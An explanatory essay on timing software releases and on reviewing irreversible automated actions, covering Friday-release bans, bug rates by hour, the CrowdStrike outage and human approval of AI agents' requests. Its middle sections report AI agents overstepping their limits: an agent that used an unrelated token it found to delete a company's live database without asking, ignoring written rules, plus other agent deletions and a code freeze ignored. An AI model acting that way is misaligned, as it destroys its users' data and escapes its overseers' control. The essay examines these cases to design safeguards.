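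Failures that software can reverse automatically do less harm at night. If rollback ends a failure within ten minutes, a faulty release to 10% of users disrupts about 1,700 user-hours by day and 170 at night. Daytime releases are better for failures that software can't reverse. If people need one hour to repair these by day and six hours at night, then with the figures in the table, daytime is better overall when more than about one failure in ten needs people. Amazon gives a similar reason for its calendar, which is that engineers may have to finish the recovery by hand after an automatic rollback.

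### Bans on Friday releases

A fault that appears on Friday evening can do damage for two days while most of the team is away. DESY tries to avoid maintenance on Fridays or before Monday afternoon. Supporters of a ban on Friday releases also argue that nobody can guarantee a release is safe, and that a faulty one could disrupt people's weekend plans.

Charity Majors, founder of the monitoring tools company Honeycomb, argues against bans on Friday releases on her blog, charity.wtf. She thinks a ban treats a symptom, because a team that is afraid to release on Friday has poor tests, poor monitoring or slow repairs, which also get people woken up on other days. A ban also makes finished changes pile up. When several are released together and something breaks, engineers have to find which one caused it, and the people who wrote them may have moved on to other work. If a team wants a quiet period,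 she suggests that it stop adding finished code to the shared version, so that unreleased changes don't accumulate.

Suppose a team finishes five changes every working day, and each has a 2% chance of a serious fault. If the team bans Friday releases and holds those changes until Monday, the chance of at least one fault in Monday's release rises from 10% to 18%, and engineers have ten changes to investigate instead of five. If a fifth of faults appear only after everyone has gone home, the ban prevents about one disrupted weekend a year. That may well be worthwhile if the team can quickly identify a faulty change, but otherwise it may lose more time on Mondays than it saves at weekends.

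Majors compares two companies where she worked. At Parse, which discouraged Friday releases, alerts followed about a third of releases and woke people a couple of times a week. At Honeycomb, which releases on Fridays, alerts wake nobody more than a couple of times a year. But Honeycomb also releases one change at a time, automatically and soon after a developer finishes it, and its developers check the results, so the comparison is better evidence for those practices than for Friday releases.

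She accepts that a ban is sensible for teams that can't find problems before their customers do. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether good engineering makes the ban unnecessary. Amazon's practice suggests it doesn't always, because many of its teams have staged releases and automatic rollback but still avoid releasing on Fridays.

### Bugs by hour and by weekday

Far more studies of software faults have measured when developers write code than when companies release it. *Do Time of Day and Developer Experience Affect Commit Bugginess?* (Eyolfson, Tan and Lam, 2011) examined more than 250,000 commits, which are sets of changes recorded in a project's history, to the Linux operating system and the PostgreSQL database. The researchers searched for commits with "fix" in their description and counted as buggy the earlier commits that had last changed the same lines. They later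 added Xorg, which handles graphics, in *Correlations between Bugginess and Time-Based Commit Characteristics*. The table gives the share of buggy commits from the later paper.

| Project | All hours | 8 a.m. to noon | Midnight to 4 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 25.6% | 22.6% | 29.4% |
| PostgreSQL | 24.3% | 19.8% | 26.5% |
| Xorg | 20.3% | 18.0% | 24.1% |

Commits after midnight were 30 to 34% more likely to be buggy than morning commits. The increase in accidents on night shifts is about the same size, though this may be a coincidence. The measure of bugginess is rough. When the researchers checked a sample of supposed bug fixes by hand, 13% to 25% had not fixed a bug, and some real fixes only adapted old code to new requirements.

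Eyolfson's group found a correlation between the hour of a commit and whether it was buggy, but did not claim to know the cause. Less experienced Linux developers did more of the work between midnight and 2 a.m., but the pattern appeared among both experienced and inexperienced developers. Experience made a bigger difference than the hour. About 21% of experienced developers' commits were buggy, compared with 30% of the others'.

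The timing does not fit the circadian low well. In the 2011 Linux data, the excess was clear from midnight to 3 a.m., but commits between 3 and 6 a.m. did not differ significantly from the average. If the body clock were the main cause, those later hours should be among the worst. Developers still working at 1 a.m. may have been awake since early morning, while some of those working at 5 a.m. have probably just got up. Sleep pressure is therefore a more plausible cause than the body clock, although late-night commits may also be larger or different in other ways.

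The evidence about Fridays is weaker. Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005), in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*, studied the programming tool Eclipse and the browser project Mozilla. In Eclipse, 12.2% of Friday's changes later needed a fix, compared with 11.4% on average. In Mozilla, the figures were 46.2% and 41.5%.

About half of the small Eclipse excess comes from the kind of work developers did on Fridays. Bug fixes were almost three times as likely as other changes to need another fix, and they made up 24.0% of Friday's changes, compared with 20.8% on average. With the average mix of work, about 11.7% of Friday's changes would have needed a later fix. In Mozilla, the share of bug fixes on Fridays was almost exactly average, so the mix of work can't explain the excess there. Eyolfson's group did not find the Friday pattern in their 2011 data. Linux commits were buggiest on Mondays and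 PostgreSQL commits on Sundays, and the differences between days were small.

None of this tests when a company should release software. In Linux and Xorg, the recorded time is when the programmer saved the change on their own computer, and the code reached users later. Linux bugs lasted 1.38 years on average before someone fixed them. A ban on night releases wouldn't stop a mistake made at 1 a.m. from being released at 10 a.m., but a second review in the morning might.

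The times recorded for PostgreSQL are closer to the hour of approval, because they mark when one of a small group of trusted developers added a change to the shared code, usually after others had written and reviewed it. Changes added after midnight were buggy about two percentage points more often than average, so the final check may be less reliable then. The difference is small, however, and changes added between 6 and 10 p.m. were also buggier than average.

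All of these data are from 2011 or earlier, before many current release tools existed, and companies' own release records would be better evidence.

### Worldwide services and the CrowdStrike update

A worldwide service, like a national telephone network, has no single quiet hour. Scout's developer concluded that there was no perfect time to make changes and chose the hour that suited the team.

A better answer is to release changes in stages. A Seattle company can release first in Tokyo at 10 a.m. Seattle time, when its engineers are at work and most of its Japanese customers are asleep. Majors similarly suggests trying changes that involve time zones first in New Zealand, where there are few users. Only the first stage can benefit from this timing.

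On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers around the world at once. The update was a small configuration file meant to help its software recognise new attacks on Windows computers. The update made the computers crash, and many crashed again whenever they restarted. The failure grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices.

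CrowdStrike sent the update at 4.09 a.m. Coordinated Universal Time, which was 11.09 p.m. on Thursday at its headquarters in Austin, Texas, and 2.09 p.m. on Friday in Sydney. A ban on Friday releases would have stopped the update if the ban followed Sydney time, but not if it followed Austin time. A ban on night releases in Austin would have delayed the update until morning. At 10 a.m. in Austin, fewer Australian office computers would have been on, but many more American ones would have been.

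Having more engineers at work would also have done little for computers that had already crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers could not run long enough to download the correction. Staff at the affected organisations had to start these computers in recovery mode and delete the file by hand. Rollback works only if the failed system can still receive instructions, as Rogers found when its engineers lost remote access.

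Releasing the file in stages would have helped at any hour. CrowdStrike already let customers delay new versions of its main program, but it sent this type of file to everyone at once. If it had first sent the file to 1% of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, and stopped when those failed, only about 85,000 would have crashed. The crashes were almost immediate, so waiting an hour before the next stage would probably have been enough. Amazon's four or five working days would be too slow for this kind of file, because attackers can act while customers wait for protection. CrowdStrike later promised to release such files in stages, starting with a small group of computers.

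### Changes that can't be made in small steps

Some changes, such as a new database format, are hard to release to a tenth of users. Once new code has saved data in the new format, the old code may not be able to read it, so going back would break the system. Engineers can often split the change into two releases. They first release code that reads both formats. Once that code is running everywhere, they release code that writes the new format. If the second release fails, they can go back to the first, which can still read all the data.

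*How to Ditch Scheduled Maintenance* (Arsenault, 2014) describes other methods that the engineer Doug Barth recommended. Engineers can run new code beside the old code and record the new code's errors without relying on its results. Companies can also spread data over many servers, so that engineers can work on one during the day without interrupting the service.

For a public launch at a fixed time, engineers can install the new code in advance with the feature switched off, then switch it on at launch. If the feature fails, they can switch it off without a rollback, as AWS's *Implement change* explains. Switching it off won't restore data it has deleted or recover money it has sent.

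When a change to a central network affects everyone at once, its timing should depend on how long a repair is expected to take. If engineers have practised reversing the change and can do it in 30 minutes, 1 a.m. is a good choice. If finding a fault could take 14 hours, as it did at Rogers, a weekend morning may be better. Fewer users are at risk then than on a weekday, and the company can pay its full team and the manufacturer's specialists to come in.

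## An AI agent that deleted a company's database in nine seconds

Companies can choose the hour of a software release because someone decides when it starts, but an AI agent with enough access can change a live system without anyone deciding when. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage bookings and payments.

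Most accounts of the incident are based on a post that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published on X the next day (*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model.

### The deletion

The agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when its login details failed. It found an access token, which works like a password for software, in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to manage web addresses through Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's software and data. He writes that he didn't know the token also allowed deletions.

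The agent used the token to send Railway a single command to delete a storage volume, which held the live database. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane gives the time of the deletion only as Friday afternoon. He posted on Saturday that it had happened more than 30 hours earlier, so it must have happened before about 6 p.m. on Friday. That is many hours before the circadian low for anyone who sleeps at night.

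It is less clear whether anyone was watching. The blurb for ServiceNow's video interview *Did you know Jer from PocketOS came to K26?* describes Crane watching the agent delete the database, but this is promotional wording, not his own. In ServiceNow's fuller article, *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, the interviewer reports that the agent didn't ask for permission and worked much faster than Crane could review. Crane writes that he alerted Railway within 10 minutes, so he was at least awake and noticed quickly.

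### Loss and recovery

Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, according to Crane, so they were deleted with it. The newest backup he could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it, and on Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars whose bookings were no longer in the system. Crane spent the day helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

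Railway recovered the missing data on Sunday (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, ABC News). Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, told ABC that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. By then, PocketOS had gone without three months of data for about two days.

The reason for the gap is unclear. Crane writes that Cooper replied to his first alert on X, but that more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. After the recovery, Crane said that Cooper had stepped in "the moment he found out". *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, may explain part of the gap. He writes that Railway keeps additional backups at another site for every customer, but that the deletion made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on screen. He doesn't say which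 backup the team used.

The data loss was therefore reversible, but PocketOS didn't know that on Friday. The recovery came too late for the customers who turned up on Saturday.

### Railway's delayed deletion

Railway already had a safeguard against this kind of mistake, which Abdelwahab had described in an earlier post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*. When someone deletes a volume through Railway's website, the system checks that the person is an administrator, schedules the deletion for 48 hours later, and emails the administrators, who can cancel it before then.

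The agent's command went through an older route that skipped the delay. The simplified code in the earlier post also has a path that deletes immediately if a request doesn't ask for the delay or lacks certain information, such as the user's identity. Abdelwahab doesn't say whether the agent's command followed that path. It would be safer to delay or refuse the deletion when information is missing.

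After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by other software, and delayed the deletion of backups too. It also promised to clarify how much access each token gives. Abdelwahab writes that "this issue can't happen moving forward", which is reasonable if he means the immediate deletion of a volume. But an agent that can log in to a database could still empty it without deleting the volume.

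### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it listed the rules it had broken, including "I guessed instead of verifying". Many news reports quoted this as a confession. It is not evidence of the agent's reasons, because a language model can write an explanation that fits the conversation whether or not it matches what led to the earlier command.

ServiceNow makes the same point and recommends relying on session logs, which record what an agent did and in what order. Some of the text can be checked this way. Crane showed the interviewer the session log and his instruction file, which told the agent not to guess and not to run destructive commands unless asked. These records can show that the agent had the rules and broke them. The order of events is also consistent with Crane's account that the agent was trying to "fix" the login problem, but the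 records can't show that this was its aim.

ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, so it has a commercial interest in the story. Railway's confirmation is more useful because the company had reason to dispute Crane's account but agreed about the token, the command and the immediate deletion. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), its reporter had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. The description of the harm to rental firms comes from Crane alone.

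### Two later reports

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The evidence is much weaker than for the PocketOS deletion, because TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* attributes the story to a Reddit post that the poster has since deleted.

A single report like this can easily be wrong about the cause. In a case discussed on Hacker News, a developer blamed Claude Code for destroying his work, then found that a tool he had built himself was responsible. But agents do sometimes delete files. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, whose team investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. The deletions happened most often when users had given the model full access to their computer and switched off the protections that confine it. The model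 tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake.

The October 2026 case involves the Swedish edition of *The Challenge*, a television competition. The season's finished edit was deleted from a production server weeks before broadcast. The backup system had failed, so the producers had to edit the season again from the surviving raw footage. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the server was responsible. TV4, the channel that commissioned the programme, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. Both accounts could be partly right if a person gave an agent too much access, but the agent's role is unconfirmed.

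### What a rested overseer could have done

The agent didn't ask before deleting PocketOS's database, so nobody had a chance to approve or refuse the deletion. A person watching the screen would have had to notice the command, understand it and stop it almost at once. The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, so even a very alert person might have taken it for a test volume.

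The time of day therefore didn't affect whether the deletion happened. If an agent acts alone, the chance that a serious error gets through (p) is the same at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m. Only the harm the error does (L) changes with the hour.

For PocketOS, L depended on how soon someone noticed and how soon Railway could restore the data. If the agent had deleted the volume at 3 a.m. while Crane was asleep, he might not have known until rental firms opened. But a deletion at 3 a.m. on a Tuesday could have done less harm than one on a Friday afternoon if Railway's staff found the backups faster on a working day. Railway hasn't said whether the weekend slowed it down.

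An overseer has more time to stop a slower deletion. If the agent in the September report deleted files at a steady rate, stopping it after 30 seconds would have limited the loss to about 14,000 files and saved 34,000. But someone would have had to be watching closely, and people use agents largely to avoid doing that.

Crane could have prevented the deletion earlier by keeping the token out of the agent's reach. Information Age reports that he replied to critics that he "didn't give it access, it found it". But an agent that can read a file can use any password in it. Being well rested when he stored the token wouldn't have helped Crane much, because he didn't know what the token could do.

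### Where the chain could have broken

Several safeguards could have prevented the loss or made it brief, each at a different point.

| Point in the sequence | Safeguard | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent searches the files | Keep tokens for the live system elsewhere | The agent has no means of access |
| The agent sends the command | A token that can only manage web addresses | Railway's system refuses the command |
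| Railway's system receives the command | Confirmation by a person | The command waits |
| Railway's system starts the deletion | A 48-hour delay | An administrator can cancel |
| The volume is gone | A recent backup elsewhere that PocketOS can reach | PocketOS restores its own data |

Keeping the token elsewhere or limiting what it can do works even when no one is awake. Crane writes that every token had full access, but Railway's Abdelwahab writes that the company also offered tokens limited to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project. As he describes them, those limits control where a token works, not which commands it can send. A token restricted to the test environment would have protected the live database, but one restricted to the live environment, which Crane may have needed for his web addresses, might still have allowed the agent to delete the database.

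A confirmation has to come from outside the agent's control, because an agent can type "DELETE" as easily as a person can. Crane suggests a text message or email. The request also has to name the volume and state what depends on it, because being rested helps a reviewer little if the request shows only an identification number.

Requiring confirmation for every deletion would disrupt automated scripts, which often delete things legitimately with nobody present. This may be why Railway chose a delay. Software from Prisma, which makes database tools, blocks the most destructive commands from agents it detects until a person consents. This works only if the software recognises the agent, and at PocketOS the command looked like one from any other program. Prisma considers the measure insufficient.

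With a 48-hour delay, Crane could have cancelled the deletion when he noticed it 10 minutes later. But a delay that starts at 3 p.m. on Friday ends at 3 p.m. on Sunday. If a small company's administrators don't read the warning email over the weekend, the volume will be gone before they return to work.

### Time limits that an agent can ignore

A code freeze is a period when an organisation forbids all changes to its software. Like a rule against working at night, a freeze protects a system only if something enforces it. Fortune (2025) reported that after an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's live data in July 2025, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged complaints about the "code freeze". He said Replit was building a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking their code, and was automatically separating test databases from live ones.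 Crane's written rules had the same weakness as an unenforced freeze, because the agent could read them and still send the command.

Scheduling risky operations for when people are alert helps only if the system stops and waits for a person's approval. Suppose an agent attempts a disastrous command once in every 1,000 tasks. Over 10,000 tasks, it causes ten disasters if nothing stops it, whatever the time of day. If a rested reviewer has to approve each of these commands and wrongly approves one in ten, the number falls to one. If a tired reviewer makes 30% more mistakes, it falls to 1.3. These rates are invented, but at similar rates, requiring review prevents about nine disasters, and using a rested reviewer instead of a tired one prevents another 0.3.

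Stopping would also have caused little disruption at PocketOS. The agent was working on a test system, so the login problem could have waited until Crane had time to look at it, even if that meant Monday morning.

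## Whether irreversible automated actions should wait for a rested reviewer

Once a system stops an agent's command and asks a person to approve it, someone has to decide who that person is and when they look at it. One proposal is to hold irreversible actions until the reviewer has slept. As a procedure, it has six steps:

1. Software classifies each action by whether anyone can undo its effects, and treats an action it doesn't recognise as irreversible.
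2. Reversible actions run at once.
3. The system holds every other action and records the agent's reason for it, what it would change, what waiting costs and a deadline.
4. In the morning, a named reviewer who has slept approves or refuses it.
5. Before running an approved action, the system checks that nothing relevant has changed since the agent asked.
6. If an action can't wait for that reviewer, the system sends it to someone on duty.

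Engineers have built several of these steps separately, but nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure or measured whether waiting for a rested reviewer prevents mistakes.

### Which actions to hold

Deciding what counts as irreversible takes judgement. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the commands that agents can use into five classes, from R0 for those that only read data to R4 for those that are hardest to undo, such as sending information to outsiders. An action counts as fully reversible only if the earlier state is fully recorded, the agent or its user can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. The deletion at PocketOS failed the second condition because the company needed Railway to recover its data.

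These definitions were hard to apply consistently, even for the people who wrote them. They drafted classes for 536 commands, and Sufi then rated 148 of them with help from an AI model. Only 75 of his ratings matched the draft, and 67 were stricter. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about whether an outsider might notice a change or who could reverse it. An organisation that adopts such a list should expect disagreement over many of its entries.

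Some irreversible actions, such as sending a meeting reminder, are too minor to hold for a rested reviewer. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore grades twelve classes of action by both reversibility and consequence. Drafting an email for a person to check is fully reversible, moving money is irreversible, and filing a report with a regulator is irreversible and also has legal effect.

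### Holding an action and releasing it

Software can already pause an agent's work until a person approves it, and Cloudflare's developer guide *Human-in-the-loop patterns* explains how to set this up.

As the Chernobyl test showed, an approval can go out of date during a long wait. Several designs for controlling agents guard against this. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a system that records a person's approval, then evaluates the action again before releasing it. The system in *Right to History* (2026) likewise rechecks the agent's permissions, which may have changed during the hold. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a $7,200 revision that stops a payment the system had allowed earlier. But software can recheck only the conditions someone thought to list, so the reviewer should also see how long the request has been waiting.

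*Right to History* treats a request as refused if nobody responds by the deadline. That is sensible for a deletion, but not for renewing a security certificate that expires at 6 a.m., because doing nothing takes the service down. Requests of this kind should go to someone on duty when the deadline passes.

A post on the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) describes an agent that correctly refunded a duplicate charge and emailed the customer at 3.14 a.m. The customer assumed someone had stolen their card details, so they opened a fraud case with their bank. The post recommends that agents work through the night but hold any action that will interrupt a person until a suitable hour. The agent assigns each held action one of three urgency levels and must justify its choice, while ordinary code works out the local time and holidays.

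This protects the person who receives the message but doesn't correct for a tired approver, and the post reports no test. Letting the agent choose the urgency is also risky when the reviewer is supposed to check the agent's judgement. An agent that wrongly decides to delete something may also be wrong about how soon to do it. Setting a maximum urgency in advance for each type of action would be safer.

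In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the attention that oversight needs. They recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that let reviewers rest, but they don't suggest holding actions overnight. Theirs is a position paper and includes no trial of these measures.

### The waiting period for encryption keys

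For more than a decade, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has made customers wait before it deletes their encryption keys. Deletion is irreversible, and once a key is gone, nobody can read the data it encrypted. When AWS first let customers delete keys, it required them to wait between 7 and 30 days, which AWS (2015) said would give them time to check whether they still needed the key.

AWS says it now waits 30 days by default before deleting an encryption key. The person requesting the deletion first sees a warning and the date each key was last used. Once they confirm, the key stops working immediately, but AWS doesn't destroy it until the waiting period ends. Customers can set an alarm that goes off if a person or program tries to use the key during that time. They can also cancel the deletion at any point before the period ends, but the key stays disabled until they enable it again, according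 to AWS's *Cancel key deletion*.

The wait before a key is deleted mainly helps by letting customers see what the deletion would break while they can still cancel it. Even a rested reviewer might not know that a payroll program depends on the key. If the program runs every week, it will fail during the wait and set off the alarm. Thirty days also include many working mornings, so it hardly matters whether the person who made the request was tired. The key stops working at once, so a customer who wants the data to be unreadable gets most of that benefit without waiting.

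A waiting period with an alarm can miss keys that people rarely use. If a company opens an archive every 90 days and someone schedules the key's deletion at a random point in that cycle, the chance that anyone tries the key is about 33% during a 30-day wait and 8% during a 7-day wait. Some programs also keep working with a temporary key they have already unlocked, and fail only when they next need the main one. With asymmetric keys, people outside AWS can keep encrypting data with the public key, which the alarm can't detect. AWS advises customers who are unsure about deleting a key to disable it instead.

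AWS's delay also differs from the proposed procedure in that AWS deletes the key at the end of the period even if everyone has forgotten about it, whereas a held action would stay on hold or expire. Automatic deletion after a long wait works for keys because many people and programs might notice a mistake before the key is deleted. It would work poorly for a payment to the wrong person, since nothing would fail during the wait to reveal the mistake.

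### When waiting pays

In an invented example, an agent asks at 3 a.m. to delete a set of records. Such requests are wrong 2% of the time, and a wrong deletion costs $200,000. A tired reviewer misses half of the wrong requests, while a rested one misses a fifth. Holding the request until morning costs $500.

loss at night = 0.02 × 0.5 × $200,000 = $2,000

loss in the morning = 0.02 × 0.2 × $200,000 + $500 = $1,300

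Waiting saves $700 on average. The answer changes if any of the assumptions does.

| Assumptions | Review at night | Wait until morning | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $2,000 | $1,300 | Wait |
| A pile of held requests makes the morning reviewer miss 45% | $2,000 | $2,300 | Don't wait |
| A mistake costs only $5,000 | $50 | $520 | Don't wait |
| The tired reviewer misses 26%, not 50% | $1,040 | $1,300 | Don't wait |

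With the other figures unchanged, waiting pays only if the morning reviewer misses fewer than 37.5% of wrong requests, or if a mistake costs more than about $83,000. The calculation leaves out good requests that a reviewer wrongly refuses, which would matter if tired people tended to refuse when in doubt.

The last row of the table is the least favorable to the proposal. It assumes that tiredness increases a reviewer's misses by 30%, in line with the increase in accidents on night shifts, whereas the original example assumes 150%. If the true effect is nearer 30%, a mistake has to cost more than about $417,000 before a $500 delay is worthwhile.

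### How carefully people review agents' requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for its work. They may often do so because they want something different rather than because the plan is dangerous, but they evidently read the plans.

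To measure carelessness, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command that would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check, in which an AI model reviews each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

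If these rates applied to the example above, a reviewer near the start of a session would miss 83% of wrong requests, for an expected loss of $3,320. One who had already seen 50 requests would miss 95%, for an expected loss of $3,800. Even if a night's rest fully restored the reviewer's attention, it would save $480, which is less than the $500 cost of waiting. The automated check would have an expected loss of $440 and require no wait.

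The testers probably did worse than a careful engineer would at work, because a mistake in the test environment couldn't damage anything they owned. Anthropic was also comparing human review with a feature it wanted customers to adopt. In its earlier test on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping, the automated check missed 17%, which would make the loss in the example $680. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

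An automated check gains very little from a human reviewer who approves by habit. In the study, testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check let through. Human review is worth adding only if the reviewer looks at the request differently from someone clicking through a long series of prompts.

Telling reviewers more clearly what a command will do would probably help more than waiting until they are rested. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and weaknesses in users' review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do to the files, for example because the command ran a script whose contents the user couldn't see.

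Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to the news site The Decoder's report on another Anthropic study. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than from growing trust.

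Neither of Anthropic's articles on its automated check breaks the results down by time of day or by how long people had slept. The fall from 17% to 5% relates to the number of requests seen, and someone can reach their fiftieth by 11 a.m. Testers who saw more requests may also have been different people, such as those who clicked faster. The figures therefore support giving each reviewer fewer requests and more breaks, but they don't show that the same reviewer would do better after a night's sleep. The studies of tired surgeons on simulators do make some effect plausible.

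### Harm from waiting

Waiting for a rested reviewer can itself do harm. A company that learns at 2 a.m. that a thief has one of its passwords shouldn't wait until 9 a.m. to block it. In many such cases, a reversible step can stop the harm while the irreversible one waits. The company can disable the password immediately and delete the account in the morning. Similarly, a bank can freeze a suspicious payment without cancelling it, and an AWS customer can disable a key without destroying it.

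Other actions have no such first step. A payment may be due at midnight, or a hospital may need to send patients a warning. These have to go to someone on duty, even if that person is tired. In the example, running every request without review would lose an expected $4,000, so a tired reviewer who catches half of the wrong requests still saves $2,000, far more than the $700 gained by waiting for a rested one. The request should go to the person on duty whenever waiting would cost more than $1,200.

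Organisations will find it hard to estimate how much harm a delay would do for each request, and a falsely precise estimate could be worse than a rough rule. They could instead sort types of action into a few classes, each with a maximum wait, as hospitals do with emergency patients.

### Queues of held requests

Holding requests overnight leaves the morning reviewer with all of them at once. Their number depends heavily on what counts as irreversible. The software company Cosmic reports that only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible in Anthropic's study of agents in use. When Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recorded test runs in which nobody was attacking the agent, 1,904 of 8,761 actions (22%) would have needed approval. Their rules also cover actions that people can partly undo, and the tests involved tasks such as customer service, where agents often change records.

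Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions overnight and a careful review takes six minutes. If 0.8% of the actions need approval, the 80 requests are a full day's work for one person, who would pass the fiftieth during the afternoon. If 22% do, the 2,200 requests are about 27 days' work. Reviewers facing that many will approve most of them without reading them, whatever the hour, so waiting for a rested reviewer would make little difference.

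Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this problem with 125 possible agent actions. In one version, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each additional request, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system sent every action for review, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. Sending only the riskiest 64% reduced that to 42%. The result follows from the assumed decline, which Turan didn't measure in people, but Anthropic's testers also did worse as requests accumulated. *Queue & AI* (2026) similarly finds, using a mathematical model of waiting lines, that it becomes rational for reviewers who are short of time to let more low-risk and medium-risk work through unchecked.

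The best response is to limit how many requests each reviewer receives. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes that organisations plot their own error rates against daily workload and keep the load below the point where errors start to rise. Requests above the limit then form a visible backlog instead of being approved carelessly. Managers can add reviewers, give agents fewer powers, or let software decide the lower-stakes cases. The backlog adds to the harm caused by delay, so a company that keeps exceeding the limit should hold fewer types of action for review.

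### Knowing who is rested

A rule that releases requests at the start of office hours could send them to a reviewer who has been on call all night, because a system can't easily check whether someone has slept. The same can happen when surgery is postponed until morning and the surgeon has been on call overnight.

The system can partly judge whether a reviewer is rested from existing records. It can check the on-call rota and exclude anyone who answered an alert overnight or has already worked a long shift, and it can count how many requests a reviewer has handled that day. These records won't show that a reviewer was up with a sick child, so reviewers need to be able to pass requests to someone else without explaining why.

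An organisation can also test reviewers directly. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the real requests and giving a reviewer a break if they miss them. This measures the lapses the organisation cares about, whatever their cause, but it takes quite a lot of planted errors. The reviewers in the example miss 20% of wrong requests when rested and 50% when tired. With five planted errors, a rule that stops anyone who misses three or more would catch only half of the tired reviewers and would also stop about 6% of the rested ones. Five is a lot to add to a morning's work, and the result arrives only after the reviewer has ruled on real requests.

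Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who expect that will have a reason to hide their tiredness. Testing a sample of reviewers to find a safe workload seems more practical than certifying each person every morning.

### Rested reviewers at night

If rest is what matters, a company can have a rested person available at 3 a.m. instead of waiting until morning. When it is 3 a.m. in San Francisco, it is noon in Berlin. In the example, a rested colleague in Berlin could review the request without delay, which would reduce the expected loss to $800, or $500 less than holding the request until morning. If the cover costs $600 a night, it saves money on any night with two or more such requests.

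This depends on the colleague understanding the system as well as the local team does. If unfamiliarity makes them miss 32.5% of wrong requests, the expected loss rises to $1,300 and the advantage disappears. The colleague also needs the authority to refuse requests and someone to call with questions. A local night shift would know the system better, but most night workers' body clocks never fully adjust, so they would review during their circadian low.

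This objection is largely right for a large company with staff in several countries, where overnight holds make sense only for requests that need a particular expert. Waiting is more attractive for a company of five people with no one in another time zone, because it would have to pay for night cover to review only a few requests.

### Making actions reversible

A more fundamental objection is that companies should make agents' actions reversible, so that the reviewer's alertness matters less. In the example, suppose a backup reduces the cost of a wrong deletion from $200,000 to $5,000. Running the request immediately without a reviewer then has an expected loss of $100, compared with $1,300 for waiting without a backup. The backup is therefore worth up to $1,200 per request, and it works at any hour. Transplant surgeons made a similar gain when better storage let organs last until morning,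 though this reduced the harm from waiting rather than the harm from a mistake.

*Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a copy of whatever an agent is about to destroy. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that also holds back outgoing effects, such as messages, until the agent's whole task has passed its checks. If the task fails, the system restores the local files and never sends the messages.

An undo becomes less reliable as other people build on the change. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files that an agent had edited and a second person had then worked on. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the second person's work. Merging the versions kept both when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. An agent's mistake at 2 a.m. may therefore be easy to reverse at 9 a.m., before anyone has used the file, and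 much harder by the end of the day. Companies that let reversible actions run overnight should have someone check them first thing in the morning.

A saved copy also can't recall information that has left the company. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that restoring a file on one computer doesn't withdraw a published release. It recommends stronger review beforehand for actions that nobody can repair. These include publishing private data, paying a stranger, filing a legal document and destroying the last copy of something. For a small company, it seems reasonable to hold such actions overnight when a mistake would do serious harm and a delay would do little. The list of these actions should be short enough for one person to read every request properly.
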